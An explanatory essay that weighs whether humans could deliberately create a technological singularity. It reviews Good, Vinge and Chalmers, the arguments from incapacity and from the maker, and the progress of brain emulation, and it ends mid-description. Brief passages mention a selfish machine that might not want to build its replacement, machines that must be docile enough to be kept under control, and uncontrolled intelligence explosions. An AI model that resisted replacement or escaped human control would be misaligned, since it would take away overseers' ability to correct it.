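# Can humans deliberately create a technological singularity?

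## What a technological singularity is, and what creating one would mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines, which design better ones still, until machine intelligence far exceeds the human level. The statistician I. J. Good described the process in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil helped popularise it with a 2005 book.

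Some people think humans could never create a technological singularity, for the same reasons they believe nobody can copy a mind into a computer. The claim is hard to assess as stated because writers use "singularity" for several different things, "create" can mean anything from drawing up a blueprint to setting off an accident, and a task can be beyond human capacity either because it is impossible or because it costs too much.

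### Senses of "singularity"

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about how ever faster technological progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the remark and adds that von Neumann seemed to have in mind ordinary progress, not progress driven by a superhuman intellect. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) treats this as a loose sense of the word, in which technology changes faster and faster until nobody can predict the consequences.

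A much stricter sense comes from mathematics, where a function has a singularity at a point where its value goes to infinity, as 1/x does at zero. Applied to machines, it means that speed and intelligence both become infinite within a finite time. Chalmers places what he calls the core sense between these two, defining it as Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed or intelligence becomes infinite. From here on, "singularity" without qualification means an intelligence explosion that takes machine intelligence far beyond the human level.

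Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the intelligence explosion (Good), and an "event horizon" beyond which the future is unpredictable because smarter minds are shaping it (Vinge). He found the modest versions compatible but the strong versions in conflict. For example, someone who extends today's smooth curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what the event-horizon school considers unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace just when the intelligence-explosion school expects it to jump.

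Because the word is used loosely, people disagreed in 2026 about whether the singularity had begun. Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, said on a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk agreed. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasted Kurzweil's unmistakable break with Altman's picture of a gradual change that begins while people remain in control. Altman had been more guarded in a 2025 essay, where he wrote of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems improve their successors and the gains feed the next round (Shivam, *AI singularity explained*). In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Marcus complained that none of the executives, so far as he knew, had defined the term. "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity,"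 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said in TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026).

Good's sense of the term is also in current use. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported in September that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with scientists at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, had warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. In August, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, so the singularity had not yet arrived in this sense. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund meeting in October that the world was in the "early stages" of the singularity (Clark, 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity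 has begun*). Both accounts can be true, since a process can begin long before it runs without human help.

### Good's reasoning

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the worry back before Good to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. Good added a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an intelligence explosion would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Vinge's quotation of the passage includes a proviso that many others drop, which is that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under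 control.

Chalmers argues that a machine better than humans at designing machines could also design one better than itself, which does not obviously follow. Suppose that humans design a machine, M1, that is more intelligent than they are and therefore better at design. M1 can then design a machine, M2, that is more intelligent than any machine humans can design. Since M1 is itself a machine that humans designed, M2 is more intelligent than M1. The same reasoning, with M1 in the place of the humans, gives M3, and so on. The argument requires greater intelligence to bring greater design ability at every step. It shows only that each machine is capable of making a better one, and leaves open whether the gains stay large.

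In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) held that the designers of the first such machine would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and he expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He said ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. He thought it more likely than not that people would build the first one within the twentieth century, but they did not.

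The chain does not have to consist of separate machines. Good (1962) noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

### Vinge's four routes

Vinge wrote his 1993 essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, and in it he predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. To be exact, he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He named four ways it might happen:

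- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Every route except the biological one depends on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his predicted dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He thought that amplifying human intelligence would very likely be much easier than building an AI from scratch, because one can start with a working human without first understanding what a human is. Chalmers is less hopeful about amplification because a biological core limits speed and perhaps architecture. He suspects that enhanced brains would be at best a first stage, after which systems without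 a biological brain would overtake them.

Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and thought speed alone would not provide much of it. He called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's experience.

### Chalmers's three premises

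Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument that an opponent can attack at a definite place. He defines three levels of machine. Human-level AI, which he writes as AI, is at least as intelligent as an average human. Smarter-than-human AI (AI+) is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Superintelligence (AI++) is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

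1. There will be human-level AI, before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be smarter-than-human AI soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is smarter-than-human AI, there will be superintelligence soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be superintelligence, before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers deliberately chose longer periods than most advocates, who spoke of decades for the whole sequence. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest, or a deliberate ban.

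Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that it is possible to emulate a brain and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. He supports the second by arguing that whatever method produces human-level AI can probably be improved. The third premise applies Good's reasoning repeatedly until it reaches superintelligence. Chalmers expects the most promising objections to target this premise, because it assumes that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligence.

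Two of his stipulations limit the possible objections. He measures intelligence only by behaviour, so a machine that produces superintelligent outputs counts as superintelligent whether or not it is conscious. He also treats speed and intelligence as separate, so making a machine faster does not by itself make it more intelligent.

### The speed explosion

Popular accounts often run the intelligence explosion together with a second idea, the speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985 and Yudkowsky restated in 1996. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Now suppose that the designers are human-level AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. After it the AIs think twice as fast, so their next two years of subjective work take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so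 on. The total is

S = 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …

Halving every term gives S/2 = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which is the same series without its first term. So S/2 = S − 2, and S = 4. Infinitely many doublings fit into four calendar years. After n doublings the time elapsed is 4 − 4/2ⁿ years and the speed is 2ⁿ times the original. Chalmers adds the assumption that each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, which gives these values:

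| Doublings | Calendar time elapsed | Speed | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2× | 1.1× |
| 2 | 3 years | 4× | 1.2× |
| 3 | 3.5 years | 8× | 1.3× |
| 10 | 4 years less 1.4 days | 1,024× | 2.6× |
| 20 | 4 years less 2 minutes | about 1,000,000× | 6.7× |

At the four-year mark both quantities pass every finite bound, which is the strict sense of "singularity".

No physical system can follow the series to its end. Chalmers notes that relativity and quantum mechanics rule it out, and that finite energy would rule it out even in a classical universe. After sixty doublings, the next design cycle would have to finish in about 55 trillionths of a second, in which light travels 1.6 centimetres. That is too short for a signal to cross a large chip and return, let alone for two years' worth of research. Quantum mechanics also limits how many distinct steps a system with a given amount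 of energy can take per second, so unlimited speed would need unlimited energy.

More ordinary obstacles would interfere earlier. The four-year total assumes that only thinking takes time. If every cycle also needed three months in a chip factory, which faster thought could not shorten, the intervals would never fall below three months and the series would have no finite sum. Speed would still double several times a year. This is why Chalmers does not rest his case on infinity. He argues that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so a process that stops at those limits could still go far past human capacity.

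### What "create" could mean

The most demanding reading is that people directly design and build a superintelligence, a system as far above them in intelligence as they are above a mouse. Neither Good's argument nor Chalmers's requires this, and Good expected machines to do all the later designing.

On a weaker reading, people build only the first machine in a chain, a system somewhat better than they are at designing such systems, and later machines continue the improvement. Chalmers observes that the first system could in principle be well below human intelligence, provided that it could improve itself or design better systems, and that the improvement continued. He adds that it is not obvious that any such system exists.

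People might also cause the process as a side effect of something else. Vinge expected the triggering event to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved, and imagined them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. His networks that "wake up" would have no designer. He thought the economic and military advantage of each advance in automation would drive the work forward whatever governments wanted. He compared humanity to someone who sets off an avalanche, since a small push is enough and it may not be clear which push will start it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) distinguish a controlled intelligence explosion from an uncontrolled one.

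An objection can therefore rule out one reading without ruling out the others. If nobody can design a superintelligence, direct construction fails, but a chain might still produce one. If humans cannot make anything smarter than themselves by any method, the chain fails too, unless it can start with something less intelligent than humans.

### What "beyond human capacity" could mean

A singularity might be impossible in principle because a law of logic or physics rules it out. It might instead be possible in principle but unattainable in practice. Vinge described how this could happen. Some researchers conjectured that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the hardware of 1993 might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Progress in hardware might then stall before closing the gap, and the singularity would never come. A weaker claim is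 that a singularity is not attainable soon, which does not support the claim that it will never happen. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

On Chalmers's account, someone has the capacity to do a thing if, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances, they will do it. A worldwide ban or a nuclear war that prevented a singularity would therefore not show that humans lacked the capacity to create one. He concedes that the distinction is less clear when resources are short. If a project needs more energy than a civilisation has, one can say either that circumstances stopped the civilisation from using its capacity or that it never had the capacity.

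The limits of one mind do not determine what humanity can make. No single person could build the computers behind a large AI system, write their software and supply their electricity, yet companies do all of this. A civilisation pools and records the work of many people, so each generation can start where the last one stopped. This is also a problem for a quick reading of Good, because if teams and institutions design machines, a machine that outperforms any one person may still be less capable than the organisation that built it. Muehlhauser and Salamon accordingly set the end point at systems whose capabilities far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole.

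### Copying brains and training models

The comparison with mind copying needs three more terms. A brain simulation is a computer model of brain activity at any level of detail. Whole brain emulation is a simulation of one particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour, though Chalmers requires it to match only approximate patterns of behaviour. Mind uploading is whole brain emulation of a person, with the added claim that the person's mind carries over into the computer.

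In training, a computer automatically adjusts a model's numerical parameters to improve its score on data or tasks. The process does not start from a brain, and nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. In 2010 Chalmers listed machine learning, which works by training, as one possible way to reach human-level AI, along with brain emulation, artificial evolution and direct programming. Of the four, he thought only direct programming was unlikely to succeed.

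## The argument that a singularity is beyond human capacity

The incapacity argument holds that humans cannot create a singularity because they can neither copy a mind nor understand one well enough to design it. It has four premises:

1. A singularity requires a machine more intelligent than humans.
2. Humans could make such a machine only by copying a human mind or by understanding minds well enough to design one.
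3. Copying a human mind is beyond human capacity, as mind uploading and brain simulation show.
4. Understanding minds well enough to design one is beyond human capacity too.

Therefore humans cannot create a singularity.

Each premise has its defenders, but the argument as a whole has no standard text and no recognised author.

### Who holds the premises

Premise 1 follows from the definition of a singularity.

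The closest match to premise 2 is an essay by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they also considered a third route, creating something equivalent to a brain from scratch, and judged all three unlikely to succeed by 2045.

Premise 3 has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, given in The Conversation's *Could we upload a brain to a computer*, replicating a mind would mean mapping every connection among some 86 billion neurons, which is far beyond current capabilities but might become possible within a few decades. Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University, holds the strong form. "The brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it," he said, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable* (2013). According to the Nicolelis Lab, he and the mathematician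 Ronald Cicurel later wrote a book arguing that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a digital computer) will ever simulate the human brain.

Nicolelis gave several reasons in an interview with Miles, an editor at Noema magazine. He argued that evolution produced the brain through a long series of chance events that nobody can repeat, so there is no blueprint to recover, and that people cannot reverse engineer something they did not build. This is a poor reason, since engineers reverse engineer devices that other people built, and copying a finished object does not require repeating its history. He also said that nobody can predict a person's behaviour from second to second. But an emulation in Chalmers's sense only has to match approximate patterns of behaviour, just as a weather model can produce realistic storms without forecasting the rain on a given afternoon next year.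 His claim that no algorithm can describe the brain is more serious. If it is true of whatever makes people intelligent, it counts against any intelligent computer program, whether or not the program copies a brain. Other neuroscientists disagree with him. Miles cites Winfried Denk, a director at the Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology, who thought a method for digitally replicating a person's mind might exist in roughly forty years.

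Landgrebe and Smith (2026) come closest to holding premises 2, 3 and 4 together, because they argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human minds cannot create the mathematical models that general intelligence would need, even with the help of optimisation algorithms. They base this argument on the mathematics of complex systems rather than the record of brain simulation.

### Whether the conclusion follows

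The argument has a gap between its first two premises. Premise 1 requires that a smarter-than-human machine exist, while premise 2 concerns only what humans can make. If humans built a system less intelligent than themselves and it started a chain of improving systems, machines, not humans, would make the first machine smarter than people. A defender can close the gap by widening premise 2 to cover any machine able to start such a chain. The conclusion then follows from the premises, but premise 4 becomes harder to defend, because designing a modest starting system may take much less understanding than designing a mind greater than one's own.

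A more common mistake is to treat brain emulation as necessary for a singularity when it is at most one way to begin. If emulation proved impossible, Chalmers would lose one of his arguments for human-level AI, but people might still build it another way. Premise 2 is the claim that there is no other way. In the forum thread *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, a commenter made this objection to Allen, saying he was too focused on replicating human intelligence as a prerequisite.

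Of the four methods Chalmers listed, emulation is a form of copying and direct programming is design from understanding, but machine learning and artificial evolution do not seem to be either. Defending premise 2 requires showing that these two methods will fail unless their users understand minds, or that they are actually forms of copying, perhaps because the training data record what humans have said and done.

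The argument also needs a single sense of "understanding" that makes both premise 2 and premise 4 true, but the word can shift its meaning between them. In a strong sense, people understand a mind when they know how it works inside and why it gives the answers it gives. In a weak sense, they only need to know a procedure that produces one, as bakers made bread for thousands of years without knowing that yeast is alive. In the strong sense, premise 4 is plausible, but premise 2 is doubtful because knowing a procedure might be enough. In the weak sense, premise 2 is close to a truism, but premise 4 then means that nobody will ever find such a procedure, and ignorance of how the brain works is little evidence for that.

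"Copying" causes a similar problem, because mind uploading can fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Suppose engineers emulated a woman's brain so well that the emulation behaved just as she did, and philosophers then somehow established that it was not her. The upload would have failed to transfer her mind, but the engineers would still have a machine as intelligent as she was. Only a failure to reproduce intelligent behaviour supports premise 3 in the way the argument requires.

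### "Never" and "not soon"

Nobody has uploaded a human mind, but that does not show that nobody can. Also, if either premise 3 or premise 4 is limited to what people can do with present tools, it follows at most that people cannot create a singularity with those tools.

Several well-known sceptics argue only that a singularity will be difficult or slow to achieve. In a passage reproduced on the web page *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves "suppose this kind of singularity might one day occur" but say that it would be a very long time coming. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, expects human-level digital minds to be harder to build than many people project, but he fully believes they are possible and finds nothing in neuroscience, computation or philosophy to prevent them.

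In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that, if forced to guess, he would say human-level AI needed many more centuries or millennia of work. His main reason was that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that they would probably have to settle first. But he considered the singularity compatible with all known laws of physics and thought it might happen if humans survived long enough.

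Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was difficult and distant. Astronomers know what it takes to make a star out of hydrogen, so they can be confident that there is no clever shortcut, but nobody had comparable knowledge about AI. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible both a century before they were achieved and five years before. Optimists who do not know how to build AI have equally little basis for saying that it will come soon.

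### The argument by analogy

Another version of the argument holds, without examining the possible routes to a singularity, that mind uploading, brain simulation and the singularity are projects of one kind and will therefore fail together. They often appear together in public debate. The Center for Genetics and Society carried a report that describes Kurzweil as predicting both superhuman machine intelligence and the downloading of thoughts and memories into computers. Nicolelis rejected both, calling the singularity "a bunch of hot air" and saying that "downloads will never happen".

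An analogy of this sort, however, works only if whatever blocks one project also blocks the other, and two projects can have the same promoters without facing the same obstacles. Many of the obstacles to uploading come from the need to reproduce one particular brain, which means scanning it in enough detail, working out how strongly its cells influence one another, and modeling how each part behaves. A machine that does not start from a brain needs none of this. Computing power could limit both projects, but an emulation could need far more of it than another design would, because it has to imitate the biology as well as do the thinking.

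Both projects would fail if intelligence depended on something that no computer can reproduce. Nicolelis also believes that it does. He told Miles that a computer will never produce intuition, and he cited the mathematician Kurt Gödel in support. If he is right, no digital route to a singularity can succeed. But the argument would then depend entirely on his claim about computers, not on the difficulties of brain simulation.

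The analogy is stronger against a singularity in which humans merge with machines. In Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, John Horgan observed that most versions of the singularity involve boosting human brains with machinery. He argued that neither this merger nor uploading will be possible unless scientists crack the neural code, the rules by which activity in brain cells carries information. This is a real common obstacle for that kind of singularity, but it does not apply in the same way to an intelligence explosion among machines.

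People can also expect one project to fail and the other to succeed without contradicting themselves. A participant in the forum thread *Uploads are impossible* considered human uploads unlikely but thought it pretty likely that AI would wipe out biological humans.

### The argument from the maker

The argument from the maker keeps premise 1 and replaces the rest with the general principle that no mind can make a mind greater than itself. The writer Kevin Kelly described the intuition behind this principle in The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation*. Puppets cannot breathe and statues do not reproduce, so it seems a made thing must always have less in it than its maker. If people built something smarter than themselves, it is hard to see where the extra intelligence would come from.

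Kelly then gave counterexamples. Evolution, which has no intelligence, produced human minds. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, although its programmers could not have done so themselves. A defender can answer that evolution is not a mind and that chess is a single skill. Those replies defend the principle as worded, but evolution still contradicts the intuition behind it, that the greater cannot come from the lesser.

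Ashby (1956), one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, argued that a machine that can use information from its own experience can eventually show more design than its designer put in. The additional design comes from the machine's environment, which in effect becomes a second designer.

Kelly warned that there may be a threshold of intelligence that a maker must reach before it can make something greater, and that humans, even collectively, may fall below it. Evolution does not refute this narrower claim. He thought it obvious that a frog could not invent a mind greater than its own, and probable that a chimpanzee could not either. He called the belief that humans can do so an act of faith, at a time when the best sign of success he could find was Deep Blue. His claim about humans is a conjecture, and a frog's limits are little evidence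 for or against it.

Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, proved a version of the maker's principle for idealised machines. His measure of intelligence uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After all the finite numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on. A computer program stands for an ordinal if everything it prints is a program that also stands for one, and its ordinal is the smallest one larger than those of all the programs it prints. A program that stops without printing anything therefore stands for 0, and a program that prints only that program stands for 1. A machine's score is the smallest ordinal larger than those of all the programs it knows to stand for ordinals.

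Now suppose that a machine X creates a machine Y, and that X knows both Y's code and the fact that Y is truthful.

- X can use Y's code to write a program P that prints every qualifying program Y would name if it listed them forever.
- Since X knows that Y is truthful, X knows that everything P prints qualifies, and therefore that P qualifies too.
- P stands for the smallest ordinal above everything on Y's list, which is Y's score.
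- X's score is above the ordinal of any program that X knows to qualify, including P. So X scores higher than Y.

A decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends after finitely many steps, so a line of machines in which each one alone builds the next under these conditions must also end.

Alexander does not conclude that an intelligence explosion is impossible. If two machines each write part of a third and keep their parts secret from each other, neither knows the full code and the proof no longer applies. The score also measures one kind of mathematical knowledge, so Y could be much faster than X and better at practical problems while scoring lower. Present-day AI does not meet the condition about truthfulness. Developers can read every parameter of a model they have trained, but they do not know that everything it outputs is true, so the theorem does not limit what they can make.

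### What each version needs

Refuting a premise weakens the argument but does not show that a singularity is possible. For example, a working emulation of a person would refute premise 3, but it would be only as intelligent as that person, and someone would still have to find a way to improve it.

| Version | What it depends on | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacity argument | Premise 2: copying and understanding are the only routes | A machine smarter than humans, or able to start a chain that leads to one, that nobody copied from a mind or designed from an understanding of minds |
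| Incapacity argument | Premise 3: nobody can copy a mind | An emulation that behaves as a particular person does |
| Incapacity argument | Premise 4: nobody can understand minds well enough to design one | A theory of intelligence that engineers use to build an intelligent machine |
| Argument by analogy | Premise 3, plus the claim that the same obstacle blocks every kind of machine intelligence | Human-level AI while uploading remains out of reach |
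| Argument from the maker | Premise 1, plus the principle that no mind can make a greater one | A machine more intelligent overall than the people who made it |

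## How far brain simulation and mind uploading have come

Premise 3 of the incapacity argument holds that humans are incapable of copying a human mind. Nobody has emulated a human brain or a mouse brain, or even completely emulated the 300 neurons of a roundworm. But this record supports the premise only if the obstacle is permanent. If researchers mainly lack measurements that they could collect with enough effort, the record is evidence only that emulation takes a lot of work and time.

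Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define emulation more strictly than Chalmers does. They say a simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none. The standard matters even to people who care only about behaviour, because a copy that matches a brain's outputs through different causes is likely to fail in situations that nobody tested.

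### From a living animal to a running model

Researchers begin by measuring neural activity in a living animal, because a wiring diagram does not show how readily each neuron fires. Many neurons signal with spikes, which are electrical pulses lasting about a thousandth of a second. Electrodes can detect single spikes, but only from hundreds to a few thousand neurons at a time. In calcium imaging, researchers engineer neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. This covers far more neurons, but often at only 1 to 30 frames a second, too slow to separate the spikes of many neurons. Researchers can also use light to switch chosen neurons on or off, a technique called optogenetics, and see which other neurons respond.

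Next, researchers kill the animal, fix its brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice. People then proofread the result, joining fragments that belong together and separating cells the software merged. The resulting connectome shows where the synapses are (the contacts through which neurons pass signals), but electron microscopy reveals very little about the molecules that determine each synapse's strength.

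To turn the map into a model, programmers choose equations for the neurons and adjust the parameters until the model's activity resembles the recordings. Many different settings can fit the same recordings, so optogenetic experiments are valuable because they show what happens when researchers change one neuron and leave the rest alone. The programmers then connect the model to a simulated or robotic body, so that the model receives input from the body's senses and controls its muscles. Finally, they compare the model's activity and behaviour with data they did not use for fitting.

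The survey by Zanichelli and colleagues covers five species, which have reached very different stages:

| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | Best recording of single neurons | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten datasets | About half the neurons at once | Basic movement and sensing |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain | Eye control, swimming with a moving scene |
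| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About a million neurons | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly not proofread | Tiny regions, in patients | Human-sized networks with estimated wiring |

No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-neuron resolution. Imaging a brain's wiring destroys the brain, so researchers who want both activity and wiring from the same animal must record the activity first. Such paired data are very rare. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a preliminary dataset of this kind for one larval zebrafish.

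### Why data are the bottleneck

The short summary of the survey *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the survey, describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. The Fudan team used a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, at 1/120 of natural speed. But they lacked data on how the neurons connect, so they had to estimate the wiring from a magnetic resonance scan far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, roughly a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

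Computer hardware is still a constraint, especially memory capacity and the speed at which processors exchange data. In the online edition of the survey, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes) and about 10 billion billion operations a second. A mouse-scale model would need 1 or 2 terabytes of memory.

The roundworm is the hardest case for optimists about brain simulation to explain. Biologists published its connectome, the complete wiring of its 300 neurons, in 1986, and a volunteer project called OpenWorm has been building a simulated worm since 2011. The simulated worm can crawl but does not yet show the real animal's full range of behaviour, such as learning or following a chemical trail. The lack of a convincing copy after forty years might make simulating the 86 billion neurons of a human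 brain look hopeless.

However, knowing the worm's wiring is not enough to emulate it. Randi and colleagues measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head by stimulating neurons with light and filming the rest. Signals often took routes that the connectome did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Nobody could make such measurements for almost half of those forty years, since optogenetics reached the worm only in 2005. Recordings are still limited. In one of the larger efforts, Atanas and colleagues filmed about 150 head neurons in some 60 freely moving worms, at fewer than two frames a second and for about 16 minutes per animal. Modellers have therefore never had the data needed to emulate a worm faithfully.

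### What a connectome costs

Tracing one neuron of the original worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 at 2025 prices. Recent zebrafish projects spend roughly $100 per neuron. The survey's summary sets budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one, and dividing by the number of neurons gives the price that each budget allows:

- Mouse: $1 billion ÷ 70 million neurons ≈ $14 per neuron.
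- Human: $100 billion ÷ 86 billion neurons ≈ $1.16 per neuron.

At $100 per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. To meet the thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human, the price per neuron must fall sevenfold and 86-fold, respectively. It has already fallen 165-fold since the first worm connectome, and the summary projects that it will reach about $1 by 2030.

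Price per neuron understates how hard it is to map mammal brains. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's but 10,000 times the volume, so each neuron comes with about 20 times as much tissue to image and trace. Storage needs also grow with volume. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes before compression. The price thresholds also cover only the map, not recording activity, fitting a model or testing it.

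Estimates of the time and money needed to map a mouse's connectome, the connections between its neurons, have fallen quickly. Schons recounts that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, put the cost of imaging at $200 million to $300 million and the cost of human proofreading at another $7 billion to $21 billion. The total comes to $100 to $300 per neuron, and the project would have taken up to 17 years. Schons thought brain emulation absurd when he read this. He later estimated that mapping the connectome would take about five years and cost $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron.

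He based the lower figure on three developments. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size and image it with light instead of electrons. They can label neurons with combinations of proteins that show up as different colours, to tell the cells apart more easily. And Google's PATHFINDER software can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, a single stream of work would need about 750 years to get through a mouse brain, so the plan depends on running many streams in parallel. Nobody has yet combined these methods on a whole mouse brain, and Schons's figure is a forecast by someone who wants the work to happen. Still, the estimated price has fallen by a factor of 70 or more within a few years, so the task does not seem to have run into a fixed limit.

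### A model of the fly brain

The fruit fly offers the best test so far of how much a connectome can explain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled an adult fly's central brain using a connectome with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. They gave every neuron the same simple rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire. Spikes from other neurons push a neuron's voltage up or down in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The voltage then leaks back towards its resting level, unless it reaches a threshold, in which case the neuron fires and starts again from rest. Between spikes the voltage v follows

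dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

where V₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and g is the input from other neurons, which fades within a few milliseconds. The threshold is −45 millivolts. The researchers took the wiring from the connectome and relied on software predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. They tuned only one number, the strength of a single synapse, and did not train the model to behave like a fly.

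In a simulation of a fly's brain, switching on the neurons that sense sugar made a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube) fire in every run. With the connection strengths shuffled at random, the motor neuron fired in only 1 run out of 100, so the response depended on the fly's actual wiring.

Shiu and colleagues also used the model to predict, for 106 types of cell, whether activating that type would make the fly extend its proboscis, and checked by activating the same cells with light in live flies. The model was right about 10 of the 11 types it predicted would cause extension and 91 of the 95 it predicted would not. That makes 101 out of 106, or 95%, which may be the origin of the 95% accuracy reported in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. This figure makes the model look better than it is, because most cell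 types do not move the proboscis, and answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 out of 106, or 87%. Over all 164 predictions that they tested, 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% excluding these 106.

Biologists had thought that a certain group of taste neurons attracted flies to food, but in the model those neurons suppressed feeding, and experiments on live flies confirmed this. But every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so the model cannot show what happens when one neuron quiets another that is normally active. It also leaves out hunger, learning and the chemicals that neurons release beyond their synapses. One cell type that the model got wrong seems to depend on such chemicals.

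### Flies with bodies

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems, in which Shiu holds equity, released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to groom itself and eats. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more cautious than the publicity.

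Eon's engineers joined Shiu's brain model to an existing model of the fly's visual system and an existing simulated body with 87 joints. The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. For example, simulated dust activates touch neurons on the antennae, and if the signal reaches the neurons that trigger grooming, the body grooms.

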